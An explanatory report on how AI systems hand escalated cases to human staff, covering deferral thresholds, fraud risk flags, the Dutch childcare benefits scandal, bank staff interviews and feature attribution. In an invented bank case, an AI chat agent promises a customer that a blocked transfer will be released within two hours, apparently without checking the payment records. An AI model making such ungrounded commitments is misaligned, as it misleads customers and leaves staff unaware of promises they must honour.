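# Explaining an AI System's Earlier Decisions to the Staff Who Take Over Escalated Cases

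## How a case passes from an AI system to a person

Banks, welfare offices, hospitals, online shops and social media companies let AI systems deal with many cases before any member of staff sees them. A system may score a payment for fraud, read a scan, sort benefit claims, take down a post or answer a customer's message. It cannot finish some of these cases, and it is not allowed to finish others because the organisation reserves the decision for a person. *Escalation* means passing a case from an AI system to a person, for any reason, and the *receiving worker* is the member of staff who takes it over.

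By the time a case reaches a person, the AI system has usually already acted on it. It may have read records, run checks, reached a *verdict* (its own conclusion on the case, such as a score, a label, an approval or a refusal), frozen an account or made the customer a promise. The worker who takes over often knows little about what the system did, but has to decide what happens next and often has to explain the earlier decision to the customer.

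*SCOPE* (2026), a method for turning written policies into programs that can check a conversation, includes a working test for whether a reply in a customer-service chat is an escalation. A reply counts if it transfers the customer to a live member of staff, opens a ticket for a human specialist, or tells the customer that a person will be in touch. A phone number or a link to a help page does not count, because the customer still has to find a person.

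"Handoff" can also refer to a person passing a task to a machine. In *Designing Algorithmic Delegates*, Greenwood, Levy and colleagues (2025) model a person who decides whether to hand a task to a machine and does not review what the machine then does. As in escalation, the person and the machine each observe only some features of a case, so two cases that look identical to one may look different to the other.

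### Routes to a person

In *deferral*, the system escalates a case because it rates its own verdict as too unreliable to act on. With a *risk flag*, the system escalates a case because its score for fraud, harm or error exceeds a threshold. The two are easy to confuse because the system bases both on a number, but a flagged case may have a very high score, whereas a deferred case has a score that is in doubt.

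Fraud teams commonly work from risk flags. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) describes an arrangement in which an alert model screens every case and analysts see only the ones it flags. The researchers simulated this with a million synthetic bank account applications, modelled on real ones, of which 1.1 per cent were fraudulent. With the alert model set to flag 5 per cent of the legitimate applications, only about 11 in every 100 alerts were fraud, and at 15 per cent only about 6 were. A bank might still accept this many false alerts (in the study's central cost setting, one missed fraud weighs as much as about seventeen wrongful refusals), but an analyst in such a team should expect most flagged customers to be honest.

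The threshold also depends on how many analysts there are. *PixSim* (2026), a simulator of fraud in instant payments, sets its alert threshold to produce enough alerts to keep five analysts busy, at an assumed median of six minutes a case. *Deep Q-Network-based Adaptive Alert Threshold Selection Policy for Payment Fraud Systems* (2020) describes a process in which the bank first sends the alert to the customer, and fraud specialists investigate if the customer doesn't answer. Alerts that the specialists have no time for join a backlog or lapse.

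Chat systems have further triggers. In *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied them in a field experiment in August 2024 on Taobao, Alibaba's shopping platform, where staff supervised an AI agent handling standard enquiries. One algorithm tracked the customer's intent and escalated the chat when the enquiry went beyond what the agent could do, which is the trigger closest to deferral in this setting. Another escalated the chat when it detected frustration in the customer's language. Staff could also step in unprompted. Of 11,069 chats that the agent began, 44.1 per cent reached a worker because the enquiry was beyond the agent's abilities, 8.6 per cent because the algorithm detected frustration and 12.3 per cent because the worker stepped in. The agent finished the remaining 35 per cent alone.

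Wang and colleagues compared capability escalations and frustration escalations with similar chats that people had handled from the start. Capability escalations took 19.1 per cent longer, but customers were no more likely to come back about the same issue within seven days. Frustration escalations took 40.8 per cent longer, and the share of customers who came back was 6 percentage points higher. Some of the difference for frustration escalations is probably due to the matching, which used the customer's mood in the first message. The frustration group contains only chats in which the mood later worsened, so they were bound to be harder than their matches.

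A customer may also ask for a person. In its *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024), Britain's Financial Conduct Authority says that banks and other firms that delay suspicious payments will probably need to offer a live human contact, such as branch staff or a phone line.

An *appeal* comes later than the other routes, after the system's decision has taken effect. A customer, claimant or user contests the decision, for example by asking a platform to look again at a post that its moderation system removed. The worker who reviews the case may find facts in the objection that the system never had.

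### The deferral rule

Deferral is the most precisely defined of these routes. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020) traces the idea to Chow's 1970 work on the trade-off between a classifier's accuracy and the share of cases it declines to decide. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021), Bondi, Koster and colleagues describe a simple modern form, which they used to sort wildlife photographs from camera traps.

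Let x stand for the data on a case. The model turns x into a score m(x) between 0 and 1, which expresses its confidence that the correct label is 1 (fraud, say, or an animal in the picture). The designer sets two thresholds, θ₁ and a higher one, θ₂. The rule is then:

If the score m(x) is between θ₁ and θ₂, inclusive, the AI system defers to a person, whose judgment h(x) decides the case. Otherwise, the system acts on the score.

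Suppose a bank set the thresholds at 0.30 and 0.70. The system would approve a payment that scored 0.10 and reject one that scored 0.90, both without human review. It would send a payment that scored 0.55 to a member of staff.

Bondi and colleagues chose the thresholds by trying the possible pairs on a grid and keeping the pair that gave the person and model together the highest accuracy, subject to a cap on the share of cases deferred. The cap represents the staff time available.

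Muric and Minton (2026), in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, explain why a system might send staff the cases in the middle of its score range. They assume a calibrated score p, meaning that 95 per cent of cases with a score of 0.95, for example, are positive. A system that acts on the likelier label will then be wrong with probability min(p, 1 − p), which is the expected error a perfect reviewer would remove. This is 0.50 for a score of 0.50, 0.19 for 0.81 and 0.05 for 0.95. If staff can review a limited number of cases, and the aim is to get as many decisions right as possible, they should review the cases nearest 0.50. The range to review would change if the aim were different or if one kind of error were worse than the other.

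A rule that assumes a perfect reviewer, which is a large assumption, can be used to decide which cases to send but not what to send with them, because someone who never errs doesn't need to know what the system checked or did. More elaborate methods, known as learning to defer, drop this assumption. They estimate how likely the person and the model each are to be right, and pass the case to whichever has the better chance. Alves and colleagues estimate analysts' accuracy from their past decisions and also limit how many cases each analyst gets.

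Deferral does not require a numerical score. Under the *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a scheme for organising work between people and AI agents, an agent with low confidence and conflicting evidence declares that it is abstaining and gives a category, such as insufficient evidence, policy conflict or authority boundary. The protocol's coordinating software then escalates the case to a suitable person or group. The authority boundary category fits the idea of deferral less well, since an agent that has reached the limit of its authority may have a good answer but no permission to act on it.

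### An invented case: the blocked transfer

In this fictional case, a customer of a British bank ordered a transfer of £1,800. The bank's fraud model gave the transfer a score of 0.81, above the blocking threshold of 0.70, so the bank's system blocked it. The identity and device checks passed, but the payee-name check, which compares the name the customer entered with the name on the receiving account, failed. The customer never completed the questions the bank uses to find out whether a scammer has talked someone into paying. An AI chat agent promised the customer that the money would go out within two hours, and then a person took over the case.

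The transfer's score of 0.81 put it on the risk-flag route. Under the deferral thresholds in the example above, that score would fall outside the band, and the payment would have failed with no human involvement. A worker who receives the case would therefore be wrong to take the escalation as a sign that the model was uncertain. They would also be wrong to read 0.81 as an 81 per cent chance of fraud, because nothing in the case shows that the score is calibrated.

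British rules affect what the worker can do next. A bank may hold a payment of this kind until the end of the fourth business day after the order if it has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud by someone other than the payer. It must establish those grounds by the end of the first business day after the order. The FCA says they need an objective factual basis, not just speculation, and that an unusual payment is not necessarily suspicious. The bank must release the money as soon as it establishes that it should, and may not hold payments for the full four days as a matter of policy. By the same first-day deadline, it must also tell the customer about the delay, the reason for it and anything the customer needs to do. The FCA says this notice should include the grounds for suspicion unless the law forbids it.

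So the rules allow release within two hours but do not require it. They do require someone at the bank to give a reason, and the customer would learn nothing about the risk from "the score was 0.81".

### Six kinds of information

The receiving worker might learn six different things about what happened before the takeover.

| Kind of information | In the blocked transfer |
|---|---|
| The data read | The payment order and whatever account and device records the model took in |
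| The checks run | Identity passed, device passed, payee name failed, scam questions incomplete |
| The verdict | A score of 0.81, above the threshold of 0.70 |
| The reasons | Whatever produced the 0.81, so far unknown |
| The actions taken | A block on the transfer |
| What the system told the customer | Release within two hours |

Knowing which data the system used is useful partly because it shows the worker what the system didn't have. *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* (2022) gives the example of a model that reads only a chest X-ray while the doctor also has the patient's medical records. A doctor who knows this can go straight to the records for what the model missed. The note should also give the result of each check, with "incomplete" as a separate result from "passed" and "failed". For the blocked transfer, "two checks passed, one failed" would be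 accurate but would leave out the unanswered scam questions, which may be the most useful thing for the worker to follow up.

The most confusion arises between the reason for the escalation and the reasons for the verdict. The reason for the escalation is known exactly, which is that the score of 0.81 was above the threshold of 0.70. The reasons for the verdict are whatever in the data raised the score to 0.81. The model may never have used the failed payee-name check as an input, even though it seems the most obvious reason. Actions also differ from statements to the customer. The block is an action the bank has already taken, while the promise is a statement that the customer is now relying on, although no money has moved.

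Proposals for what to hand over with a case cover these six unevenly. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) sets out a minimal package: the original task word for word, a summary of progress, the reason for escalation with its evidence, the saved state of the work, and suggested next steps that the agent must label as suggestions. It doesn't list promises to the customer separately. TechTarget's *Autonomous service still needs a human handoff*, a trade press article, asks for the transcript, account history, actions already taken, the reason for escalation, next steps and any risk flags. The worker would have to read the transcript to find any promises. *Agentic Metacognition* (2025) separates the context (the original request, the conversation log, partial results and the state of the task) from a written summary of the agent's "thinking process". Of the three, it comes closest to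 keeping the record apart from the reasons.

Commercial products mostly pass on the conversation. According to *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026), Microsoft's Copilot Studio transfers the chat history and relevant variables, Intercom's Fin can add an AI-written summary, and Salesforce's Agentforce keeps the whole email thread. The documentation for these products describes no test of whether the person receiving the case understood this material. In the blocked transfer, a full transcript would contain the promise, but it would include the checks only if the chat agent had mentioned them.

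People who accept that the receiving worker needs help disagree about what kind. Some would give staff the system's reasons, because a worker who knows why the score was 0.81 can judge whether that score was right. Others would give them a record of checks, results, actions and promises, which a worker can verify without trusting any account of the model's reasoning. A third group would withhold the system's verdict until staff have formed their own judgment, because people tend to accept a machine's conclusion even when it is wrong. A fourth group argues that staff need authority and time first, because a worker who is not allowed to release the £1,800, or who has six minutes to decide, can do little with better information.

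## What staff cannot see, why, and what goes wrong

When the blocked transfer reached a person, the bank's systems already held most of what that person needed: the results of the checks, the inputs to the fraud model and the text of the promise. Information like this fails to reach staff for several distinct reasons, and a fix for one may do nothing for another.

### Where the information stops

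Staff often cannot see the reasons for a decision because the software never sends them. A fraud model may combine dozens of inputs into a score, but the payment system only has to compare that score with a threshold, so its designers may have built it to accept only a payment number and a score. In the blocked transfer, the worker would see the score of 0.81 and the block but not what raised the score, although nobody had decided to hide it.

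A bare score designed for one kind of check can become sufficient grounds for another. The Dutch benefits agency used a model to score applications for the risk of error. PwC's *Onderzoek gebruik risicoscores van het risicoclassificatiemodel* (2023), a study for the finance ministry, traced where else the scores were used. The agency also proposed odd-looking addresses for joint projects with other public bodies. It chose 107 of these addresses at least partly on the risk score, and for 56 of them the score was the only reason.

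In other cases a fuller record exists, but the caseworker cannot see it. Engineers keep logs for finding software faults, often in tools that caseworkers cannot open, and the entries may make sense only to someone who knows the code. If an outside vendor runs the model, the logs may be stored on the vendor's machines, and the bank can see only what its contract allows.

This kind of gap developed inside the Dutch agency, where PwC found that only a small group of staff understood what drove the scores. When parliament asked to see the model, the state secretary for finance replied in Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021) that there was no quick way to turn the software into readable documents. The ministry sent more than seventy related documents but could not promise that the set was complete, because most were working papers that had never entered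 a central archive.

Staff may also be unable to see what an AI chat agent looked up before it replied. When a customer asks where a transfer is, the agent's software queries the bank's payment records, receives a result and writes a reply. The transcript includes the reply but not the query or its result. Those go into the *action log*, where the software automatically records each time the system reads data, runs a check or acts. Commercial products mostly pass on the conversation, so the worker who takes over may never see that log.

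In the blocked transfer, the worker could read the agent's promise that the transfer would be released within two hours, but could not tell whether the agent had checked the payment records before making that promise. The transcript would look the same either way. A summary that a language model writes from the transcript cannot add this information and may introduce errors.

Some organisations also withhold information deliberately. A bank has good reason to limit who knows its fraud rules, because a fraudster who learned what raises the score could avoid it, and staff who talk to customers might accidentally reveal a rule. A vendor may treat how its model works as a trade secret and forbid the bank to share the details, even with its own branches. The receiving worker cannot tell whether information is being kept secret or is missing for technical reasons. Anyone trying to fix the problem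 needs to know which it is, since a programmer can add a missing field but a manager has to decide who may know a secret rule.

### The Dutch childcare benefits case

Dutch childcare benefit covers part of the cost of registered childcare, from a third for families on high incomes to up to 96 per cent for those on low incomes. The agency pays in advance and works out the final entitlement later, so parents who received too much must repay the difference. Over several years the authorities wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, and many had to repay large sums. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) examined one part of it, the agency's risk classification model.

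The agency ran this model every month from April 2013 to November 2019, for rent benefit as well as childcare benefit. The state secretary's letter and a July 2020 report by the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, describe how it worked:

1. The agency's main system drafted a decision on each new or changed application.
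2. The model compared the draft with earlier applications that staff had found to be correct or incorrect. It used several dozen indicators, such as the distance between the family's home and the childcare provider, and gave each a weight.
3. Together the indicators produced a risk score between 0 and 1. The average score was 0.05, and more than 90 per cent of applications scored below 0.2.
4. The agency held back the drafts with the highest scores and gave them to staff. In principle, staff checked every application above 0.8 and then the next highest. The number they checked depended on how many staff were available.

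Here, a risk flag sent cases to staff without an explanation. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens found that the reviewing civil servant could not see which indicators had produced the score. According to the state secretary, reviewers also did not know the score or why they had received the case. It is unclear whether the agency hid this information on purpose or never built a way to show it.

The reviewers checked each application against the legal requirements. If something seemed wrong, they asked the parent for documents. The Dutch Ministry of Finance later acknowledged that this process led staff to adjust benefits wrongly when parents did not send documents or the agency failed to record them properly. It also acknowledged that the agency had lost evidence.

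Suppose the distance to the childcare provider was the main reason for a high score. A reviewer who knew this could have asked the parent about it and perhaps learned that the provider was close to the parent's workplace. Without knowing the reason for the score, the reviewer had to search the whole application for a problem that might not exist.

One hidden indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Not having it raised the score, but was never enough by itself to produce a high one. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens ruled that using this indicator was discriminatory. The agency removed it from the childcare model in October 2018 because it no longer helped to predict errors. Reviewers who could not see the indicators could not tell when nationality had contributed to a case being sent to them, so they could not object.

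The agency also trained the model on the reviewers' decisions, using the selected applications they had handled as new examples of correct and incorrect applications. If a reviewer lowered a benefit because the agency had lost a document, the model could have learned from that application as an incorrect one. The ministry does not report that this happened, but it concluded that data specialists and reviewers need a proper way to give each other feedback.

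Reviewers could tell parents what the law required and which documents to send, but they didn't know why the agency had picked out a parent's application, so they couldn't explain it.

### How far official findings support Amnesty

Official sources confirm Amnesty's claim that the civil servant received no information about why an application had a high score. They differ from Amnesty's account on some other points.

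When the model selected a new application, payment could be delayed by up to several months, which the ministry acknowledged could put applicants in financial difficulty. Families who already received the benefit kept getting the old amount while staff reviewed a change, and the agency held back only the increase they had asked for. Amnesty International's statement that selection immediately suspended a family's payments is therefore true only of new applications.

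Amnesty also writes that parents who asked what was wrong with their application, or which evidence was missing, often got no answer. The benefits agency's own study, *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), seems to contradict this. Agency staff who had not worked on the model's cases reviewed a sample of 600 childcare files selected by the model. In 448 of them, the agency had written to ask for information, and the reviewers judged that 441 of those letters made clear what the parent had to send.

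Both accounts could be accurate. Amnesty relies on the national ombudsman's 2017 report on 232 families and on the parliamentary inquiry into the whole scandal, not on a sample of cases that the model selected. The accounts also cover different stages, since the agency's readers assessed its first request and Amnesty describes what happened when parents asked questions. A letter can list the required documents clearly without saying what looked wrong.

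Amnesty and the agency also disagree about what the model was for. Amnesty calls it a fraud detection system, whereas the agency says it looked for errors. A parliamentary committee concluded in 2024 that the model was originally meant to find errors, but that in practice the authorities confused the risk of error with the risk of fraud. PwC's findings support this, as 41 of the 79 preliminary reports on possible organised abuse that it examined used the risk scores.

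It is hard to tell how much of the harm came from the model and the way staff took over its cases. Amnesty does not attribute all of it to the model. The agency compared the 600 childcare files with 600 from another type of check, which selected people because they received large benefits. Excluding files that the agency had included because the families were recognised victims of the scandal, 146 of 500 families in the model's group were later recognised as victims, compared with 145 of 500 in the other group. The agency found no sign that staff treated the model's cases more harshly, and two outside professors validated the comparison's design and results.

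This suggests that much of the harshness came from the rules and how staff applied them, whichever route a case had taken. The evidence about the effect of the missing information is weaker, because the study did not compare reviewers who knew the reasons for selection with reviewers who didn't, and the agency deliberately avoided judging whether individual decisions were right.

The data protection authority has since turned to the tax administration's other selection tools. In August 2025, it urged the administration to draw up a plan for testing them against data protection law, including the European rule that limits decisions made solely by automated means (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, *Verzoek tot het maken van een plan*, 2025). The administration delivered its plan on 1 December 2025 (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, *Beoordeling Plan van Aanpak*, 2026).

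### Bank staff who explain automated refusals

*From Tool to Agent* (Lee, Lee and Mutlu, 2026) describes bank staff who had to answer for decisions that a system had made, whereas the Dutch reviewers could decide the case themselves. The researchers interviewed 16 American workers: six in healthcare, five in banking, and five in management or in jobs where software directed the work. Each had used an AI system at work for at least three months. The interviews lasted about 90 minutes and took place at the workplace, where participants also showed how they used the system.

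The five bank participants were bankers, branch managers and a loan officer. They worked with automated underwriting systems, which approve or refuse loans, and then told customers the result. One banker said of customers, "They're not asking the system why they were denied; they're asking me." The loan officer said the system sometimes returned only "no" or "refer with caution". He recalled two friends in very similar situations. One got a loan and the other did not, and he could only apologize to the second.

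Staff also knew things that the system had apparently not taken into account. Two branch managers described customers whose bankruptcies followed a medical insurance problem or a natural disaster. In their experience, these circumstances should have counted, but they had little opportunity to add the information or change the system's recommendation.

Lee and colleagues call this an *accountability-authority asymmetry*. It arises when the authority to issue the decision that matters moves partly or fully to the AI system, while the worker must still justify the decision, explain it or bear the consequences. It was clearest among the bank staff, who wanted something they could pass on to the customer, such as what had led to the refusal and what might change it. The doctors in the study still made the final decision, so they mainly wanted help checking the system's advice. One radiologist,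 for example, wanted to know when the quality of a scan might have limited the system's performance.

A loan refusal that a banker only passes on is not always an escalation, because the system may have finished the case. "Refer with caution" is closer to one. But the worker who receives the blocked transfer could end up in the same position as the banker. The bank owes the customer a reason for the delay, and the customer will expect the person on the phone to know it. If that person can see only the 0.81 and may not release the £1,800, they are accountable for the block but have no authority over it.

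Five interviews cannot show how common this is at banks. Each of the three kinds of work in the study also involved a different kind of system, so Lee and colleagues cannot tell whether the bank staff's needs came from the division of authority or from banking itself. They did not interview customers or the people who designed the systems. However, they cite a concurrent study by Özdemir and colleagues (2026), which reports a similar pattern among frontline supervisors, who take the blame for outcomes they can neither fully understand nor contest.

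### Five resulting failures

Missing information can lead the receiving worker into five kinds of failure. The evidence for them is uneven.

| Failure | What the worker lacks | What could happen in the blocked transfer | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated checks | Results of checks already run | The customer has to prove their identity again, although that check passed | Documented case, but the cause is uncertain |
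| Skipped checks | Knowledge that a check is incomplete | The worker releases the money although the customer never answered the scam questions | Documented case, but the cause is uncertain |
| Automatic approval of the verdict | Grounds for disagreeing with it | The worker keeps the block because 0.81 looks high | Interviews |
| Unexplained refusals | Reasons for the verdict | The worker can say only that the system stopped the payment | Documented case and interviews |
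| Broken promises | What the system told the customer | Two hours pass with no payment and no call | Reasoning from the invented case |

Repeated checks did occur in the Dutch case. In the agency's study, staff had handled 53 of the 600 sampled childcare applications from the model more than once for the same benefit year, as part of the same operation. For the other type of check, the figure was 67 of 600. Reviewers could also mark a family so that every later change went to a person. They did this in 233 of the model's 600 childcare cases and 186 of the others, but the mark led staff to ask for new documents in only 7 of the 233. These figures do not show that staff repeated work because they did not know what had already happened.

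Timing data have a similar weakness. Taobao's staff spent extra time on chats that were beyond the AI agent's abilities. They may have spent some of it repeating what the agent had done, but a longer chat does not prove that anyone repeated a check.

The Dutch files contain clearer evidence of skipped steps. By law, the agency had to send a reminder if a parent did not fully answer its first letter, and could stop the benefit only after the reminder's deadline had passed. Of the 221 parents in the model's childcare sample who had not replied fully, 71 received a reminder. For some types of case, the agency stopped the benefit when it sent the reminder.

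Hidden scores probably don't explain this. In the comparison group, only 14 of 197 such parents received a reminder, so the agency skipped this step even more often when the model had not selected the case. Missing information has a more direct effect in the blocked transfer, where a worker who sees that the identity and device checks passed may assume that the bank finished its other checks too, and never ask about the scam questions.

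Some of the evidence on automatic approval comes from outside banking. A recruiting director told Lee and colleagues that his team usually followed the AI recommendation unless someone had a very strong reason to object. He said that once there was a recommendation, "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending." This is one person's account of his workplace, but it suggests why missing information could matter. Someone who has to defend a disagreement needs grounds for it, which a score alone doesn't provide.

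The Dutch figures can be read as evidence for or against the model. PwC found that about two thirds of the applications selected for review had their amounts lowered and 6 per cent had them raised. It concluded that the agency had spared more than 60,000 people a later repayment. But the ministry had already acknowledged that some corrections were wrong, so the share of corrections does not measure how often the model was right. In the sampled childcare files from the model, parents filed 67 objections or requests for revision, and the agency granted 46.

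Reviewers did not see the score, but they may have assumed that any application on their list probably contained an error. Staff also assessed some applications that the agency had picked at random. If they could not tell these from the flagged ones, similar correction rates in both groups would suggest that staff expected errors everywhere, while a much lower rate among the random applications would suggest that the model was finding real errors.

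Unexplained refusals are the best supported of the five. The Dutch official reports and the American bank interviews cover different kinds of organisation, and in both the worker lacked the reasons that the affected person wanted. The worker in the blocked transfer has a little more to tell the customer. They could truthfully say that the payee's name did not match and that the scam questions are still open, but they could not present either as the reason for the 0.81.

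The evidence for broken promises is the thinnest. The Dutch model sent no messages to parents, and the bank staff in the interviews described systems that issued decisions but made no commitments to customers. The risk arises because a handoff can separate what the system did from what it told the customer. A worker might open the payment record, see the block and plan to investigate the next morning. The bank may still be within its legal time limit, but if the promise appears only in a chat transcript that the worker hasn't read, the customer will be waiting for money that nobody is about to send. A worker who knew about the promise could call the customer before the two hours were up and correct it.

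## Giving staff the system's reasons

Giving the system's reasons to the worker who receives the blocked transfer can help them review it. If they knew that the score of 0.81 was high mainly because the payee was new and the name didn't match, they could check those two points first. If the customer had entered "Dave's Plumbing" and the account belonged to a David Hughes, the mismatch would probably be innocent, and the worker would know that a good part of the score came from it. The worker could also tell the customer what would have led to a different result.

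The argument assumes that the worker sometimes knows what an input means in a particular case, such as that a plumber trades under one name and banks under another. A worker who sees only a score can't tell where to apply that knowledge. The argument doesn't assume that the worker is better than the model at weighing evidence.

### How feature attribution divides up a score

A *feature attribution* gives each input to a model (each "feature") a share of the credit for the score. Suppose that the failed name check is one of the fraud model's inputs after all, and that the bank runs an attribution tool on the blocked transfer. It produces this list:

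| Part of the score | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.10 |
| New payee | +0.35 |
| Name mismatch | +0.28 |
| Amount | +0.15 |
| Known device | −0.07 |
| Total | 0.81 |

The baseline is the model's score for a reference payment, here an ordinary amount sent to a saved payee with a matching name, from a device the bank has not seen before. Each contribution shows how much an input raised or lowered the score from that baseline. *The Need for Standardized Explainability* (2020) gives the general form of such explanations as a baseline plus one term for each input.

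Many tools calculate the contributions as *Shapley values*. These come from game theory, where they divide a payout fairly among players who earned it together. Here the inputs are the players and the score is the payout. Lundberg and Lee introduced SHAP, a popular method of this kind, in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). To find the contribution of the name mismatch, a tool would:

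1. Pick some of the other inputs and give them their real values from the blocked transfer. All remaining inputs keep their values from the reference payment.
2. Run the model and note the score.
3. Change the name check from "match" to "mismatch", run the model again and note how much the score changes.
4. Repeat this for every possible selection of the other inputs, and take a weighted average of the changes.

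As a formula, the Shapley value φᵢ of input i is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of inputs, S is a selection of inputs that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. The sum runs over every possible S, including the empty one. The term v(S) is the model's score when the inputs in S have their real values and the others have their reference values. The fraction with the factorials is the weight, which equals the probability that the inputs in S, and no others, switch before i if the inputs switch from reference to real values one at a time in random order. The Shapley value is therefore the average change in the score when input i switches, over all possible orders.

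The tool needs 16 scores for four inputs but would need more than a billion for 30, so in practice tools estimate the values. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) describes several shortcuts, including sampling the combinations and fitting a weighted regression.

Designers like Shapley values because no other way of dividing credit among the inputs has the same set of desirable mathematical properties. According to *The Explanation Game* (2019), some researchers have even speculated that only this method would satisfy the "right to an explanation" in European data protection law. But *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) points out that a tool can switch an input "off" in different ways, each giving a different set of Shapley values. The tool may take the input's value from a reference case, as here, or average over the values that usually accompany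 the other inputs. *The Explanation Game* includes a simple model for which SHAP gives substantial credit to an input that the model doesn't use. This can happen when two inputs usually occur together, because the unused input can pick up credit from the used one.

### Why 0.53 is the wrong answer

The customer asks whether the bank would have blocked the payment if the name had matched. The worker looks at the list, subtracts the 0.28 for the mismatch from 0.81 and gets 0.53. But when the bank reruns the model on the same payment with a matching name, the score is 0.58.

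Neither figure is a calculation error. The difference comes from the way the model combines its inputs. Because the model is invented, its whole rule can fit in a short list:

- Start at 0.10.
- Add 0.40 if the payee is new.
- Add 0.33 if the name does not match.
- Subtract 0.10 if the payee is new and the name does not match, because the two warning signs overlap.
- Add 0.15 if the amount is unusually large for this customer.
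- Subtract 0.07 if the bank knows the device.

For the blocked transfer, this adds up to 0.81. Switching the name check to "mismatch" raises the score by 0.33 if the payee is still a saved one, but by only 0.23 if the payee is already new, because the overlap deduction then applies. Each case occurs in half of the possible orders, so the mismatch's Shapley value is the average, 0.28. The tool splits the deduction evenly between the two inputs, so the new payee gets 0.35 instead of 0.40.

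The actual payment went to a new payee, and correcting the name would not have changed that. A matching name removes both the 0.33 and the deduction of 0.10, which leaves 0.58. Subtracting 0.28 instead mixes in payments to saved payees, which the customer never made. *IDP-PGFE* (2022), a paper on predicting disruptions in fusion experiments, also warns against reading a Shapley value as the change in a prediction after removing an input.

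At the bank's threshold of 0.70, the mistake would do no harm, since 0.53 and 0.58 are both too low for a block. If the threshold were 0.55, the worker would wrongly tell the customer that a matching name would have let the payment through.

The choice of reference payment also affects the list of reasons. If the bank had compared the transfer with an ordinary payment to a new payee, the baseline would have been 0.50, and the list would have attributed 0.23 to the mismatch and nothing to the new payee. The model and the transfer would be the same, but a worker who saw this list might never ask about the payee.

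### What would have changed the outcome

A *counterfactual explanation* is a statement of which change in the inputs would have changed the decision. To produce one, a tool starts from the real case, changes one or more inputs, re-runs the model and checks whether the score has crossed the threshold. It usually looks for the smallest change that works, and its designers can rule out changes that nobody could make, such as becoming younger.

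Any one of three changes would have brought the blocked transfer's score below 0.70: a matching name (0.58), an ordinary amount (0.66) or a saved payee (0.51). Deciding which of these the tool should show is partly a matter of judgment. An honest customer can correct a mistyped name, but they may not be able to pay a smaller amount if they owe £1,800, and they can't change whether they have paid the payee before.

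A counterfactual shows what would change the model's score, which may not change the risk of fraud. A scammer who had talked the customer into making the payment could also tell them which name to enter, and the score would fall to 0.58 while the danger stayed the same. The worker should also be careful about turning a counterfactual into advice. The invented model would not have blocked this payment if the name had matched, but telling the customer "Correct the name and your money will go out" makes a promise the bank might break if the model has changed by then or the scam questions are still unanswered.

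### Models that staff can read directly

An organisation can use a model simple enough for people to follow, instead of explaining one from the outside with attribution or counterfactuals. The invented fraud model is simple enough that anyone who has its six lines can work out the 0.58 without a separate tool. They can also see the overlap between the new payee and the mismatch, which the attribution list doesn't show.

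The *explainable boosting machine* is one readable model in practical use. It learns a curve for each input that assigns points to each possible value, and sometimes a table that does the same for a pair of inputs. For each case, it looks up the points, adds them and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. The calculation itself therefore gives the reasons for the score. These reasons still take some care to read because, after the conversion, the same number of points can change the score by different amounts in different cases.

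Organisations often prefer more complex models because they can be more accurate with a lot of data. Readable models also become harder to read as they grow, and a worker with six minutes for a case does not have time to study eighty curves.

### Reasons to check and reasons to pass on

A worker may want the system's reasons so they can test its verdict or explain it to the customer. A listed reason can be useful for one purpose and not the other.

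| Contribution | What the worker could check | What the worker could tell the customer |
|---|---|---|
| New payee, +0.35 | How the customer got the account details | "This is your first payment to this account" |
| Name mismatch, +0.28 | Whether the two names could belong to one person or business | "The name you entered is not the name on the account" |
| Amount, +0.15 | What the payment is for, and whether there is an invoice | "This is more than you usually send" |
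| Known device, −0.07 | Whether someone is guiding the customer by phone or controlling the device | Nothing useful |

The worker should check even the items that lowered the score. A known device, for example, does little to rule out a scam, because someone tricked into paying will normally use their own phone.

In the interviews by Lee and colleagues, doctors who were checking a recommendation asked which features had shaped it, and which alternatives the system had rejected and why. A banker who had to explain refusals asked, "Which levers do I need to pull?" In a later design exercise, the bank staff drew up explanations for customers rather than for themselves, and included counterfactuals. These findings are evidence of what staff want, but they don't show that customers would understand such explanations or do better with them.

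Staff can pass on a system's reasons only if someone supplies them, and a bank that buys its scores from another company may not have them. *Rechtsbescherming tegen risicoprofilering* (Çapkurt, 2025) discusses the *Schufa* judgment of December 2023, in which the European Union's Court of Justice dealt with this problem. Schufa, a credit bureau, calculated how likely people were to repay a loan, and bank staff almost always refused applicants with a poor score. The court held that Schufa's scoring was itself an automated decision, even though a bank employee handled the application afterwards. Otherwise, customers could not have used their legal right to information about the logic behind such a decision, because Schufa would not have been the decision-maker and the bank did not have the information.

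### Two systems in Amsterdam

The city of Amsterdam has shown its staff both kinds of reasons. It used attribution for reports of illegal holiday rentals and a readable model for welfare applications.

Amsterdam residents may rent out a home to tourists for at most 30 nights a year, to at most four people at a time. *Enforcing illegal holiday rentals*, the city's entry in the public Algorithm Register, describes a tool that helped staff decide which reports from neighbours and rental platforms to investigate first. A random forest, a model that averages the results of many decision trees, scored each report. The SHAP method then calculated which indicators had raised or lowered the score, and an overview showed these to the employee. Staff carried out a preliminary investigation, made a field visit and discussed the file before anyone made a decision. The city also appointed someone to monitor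 the tool and held workshops on its risks, so that staff would not trust it too much.

This is close to what supporters of giving reasons propose, because staff received the reasons for each case and could check them on the spot. But the entry is the city's own description of a tool it piloted and no longer uses, and it includes no figures on whether the overview changed anyone's decision.

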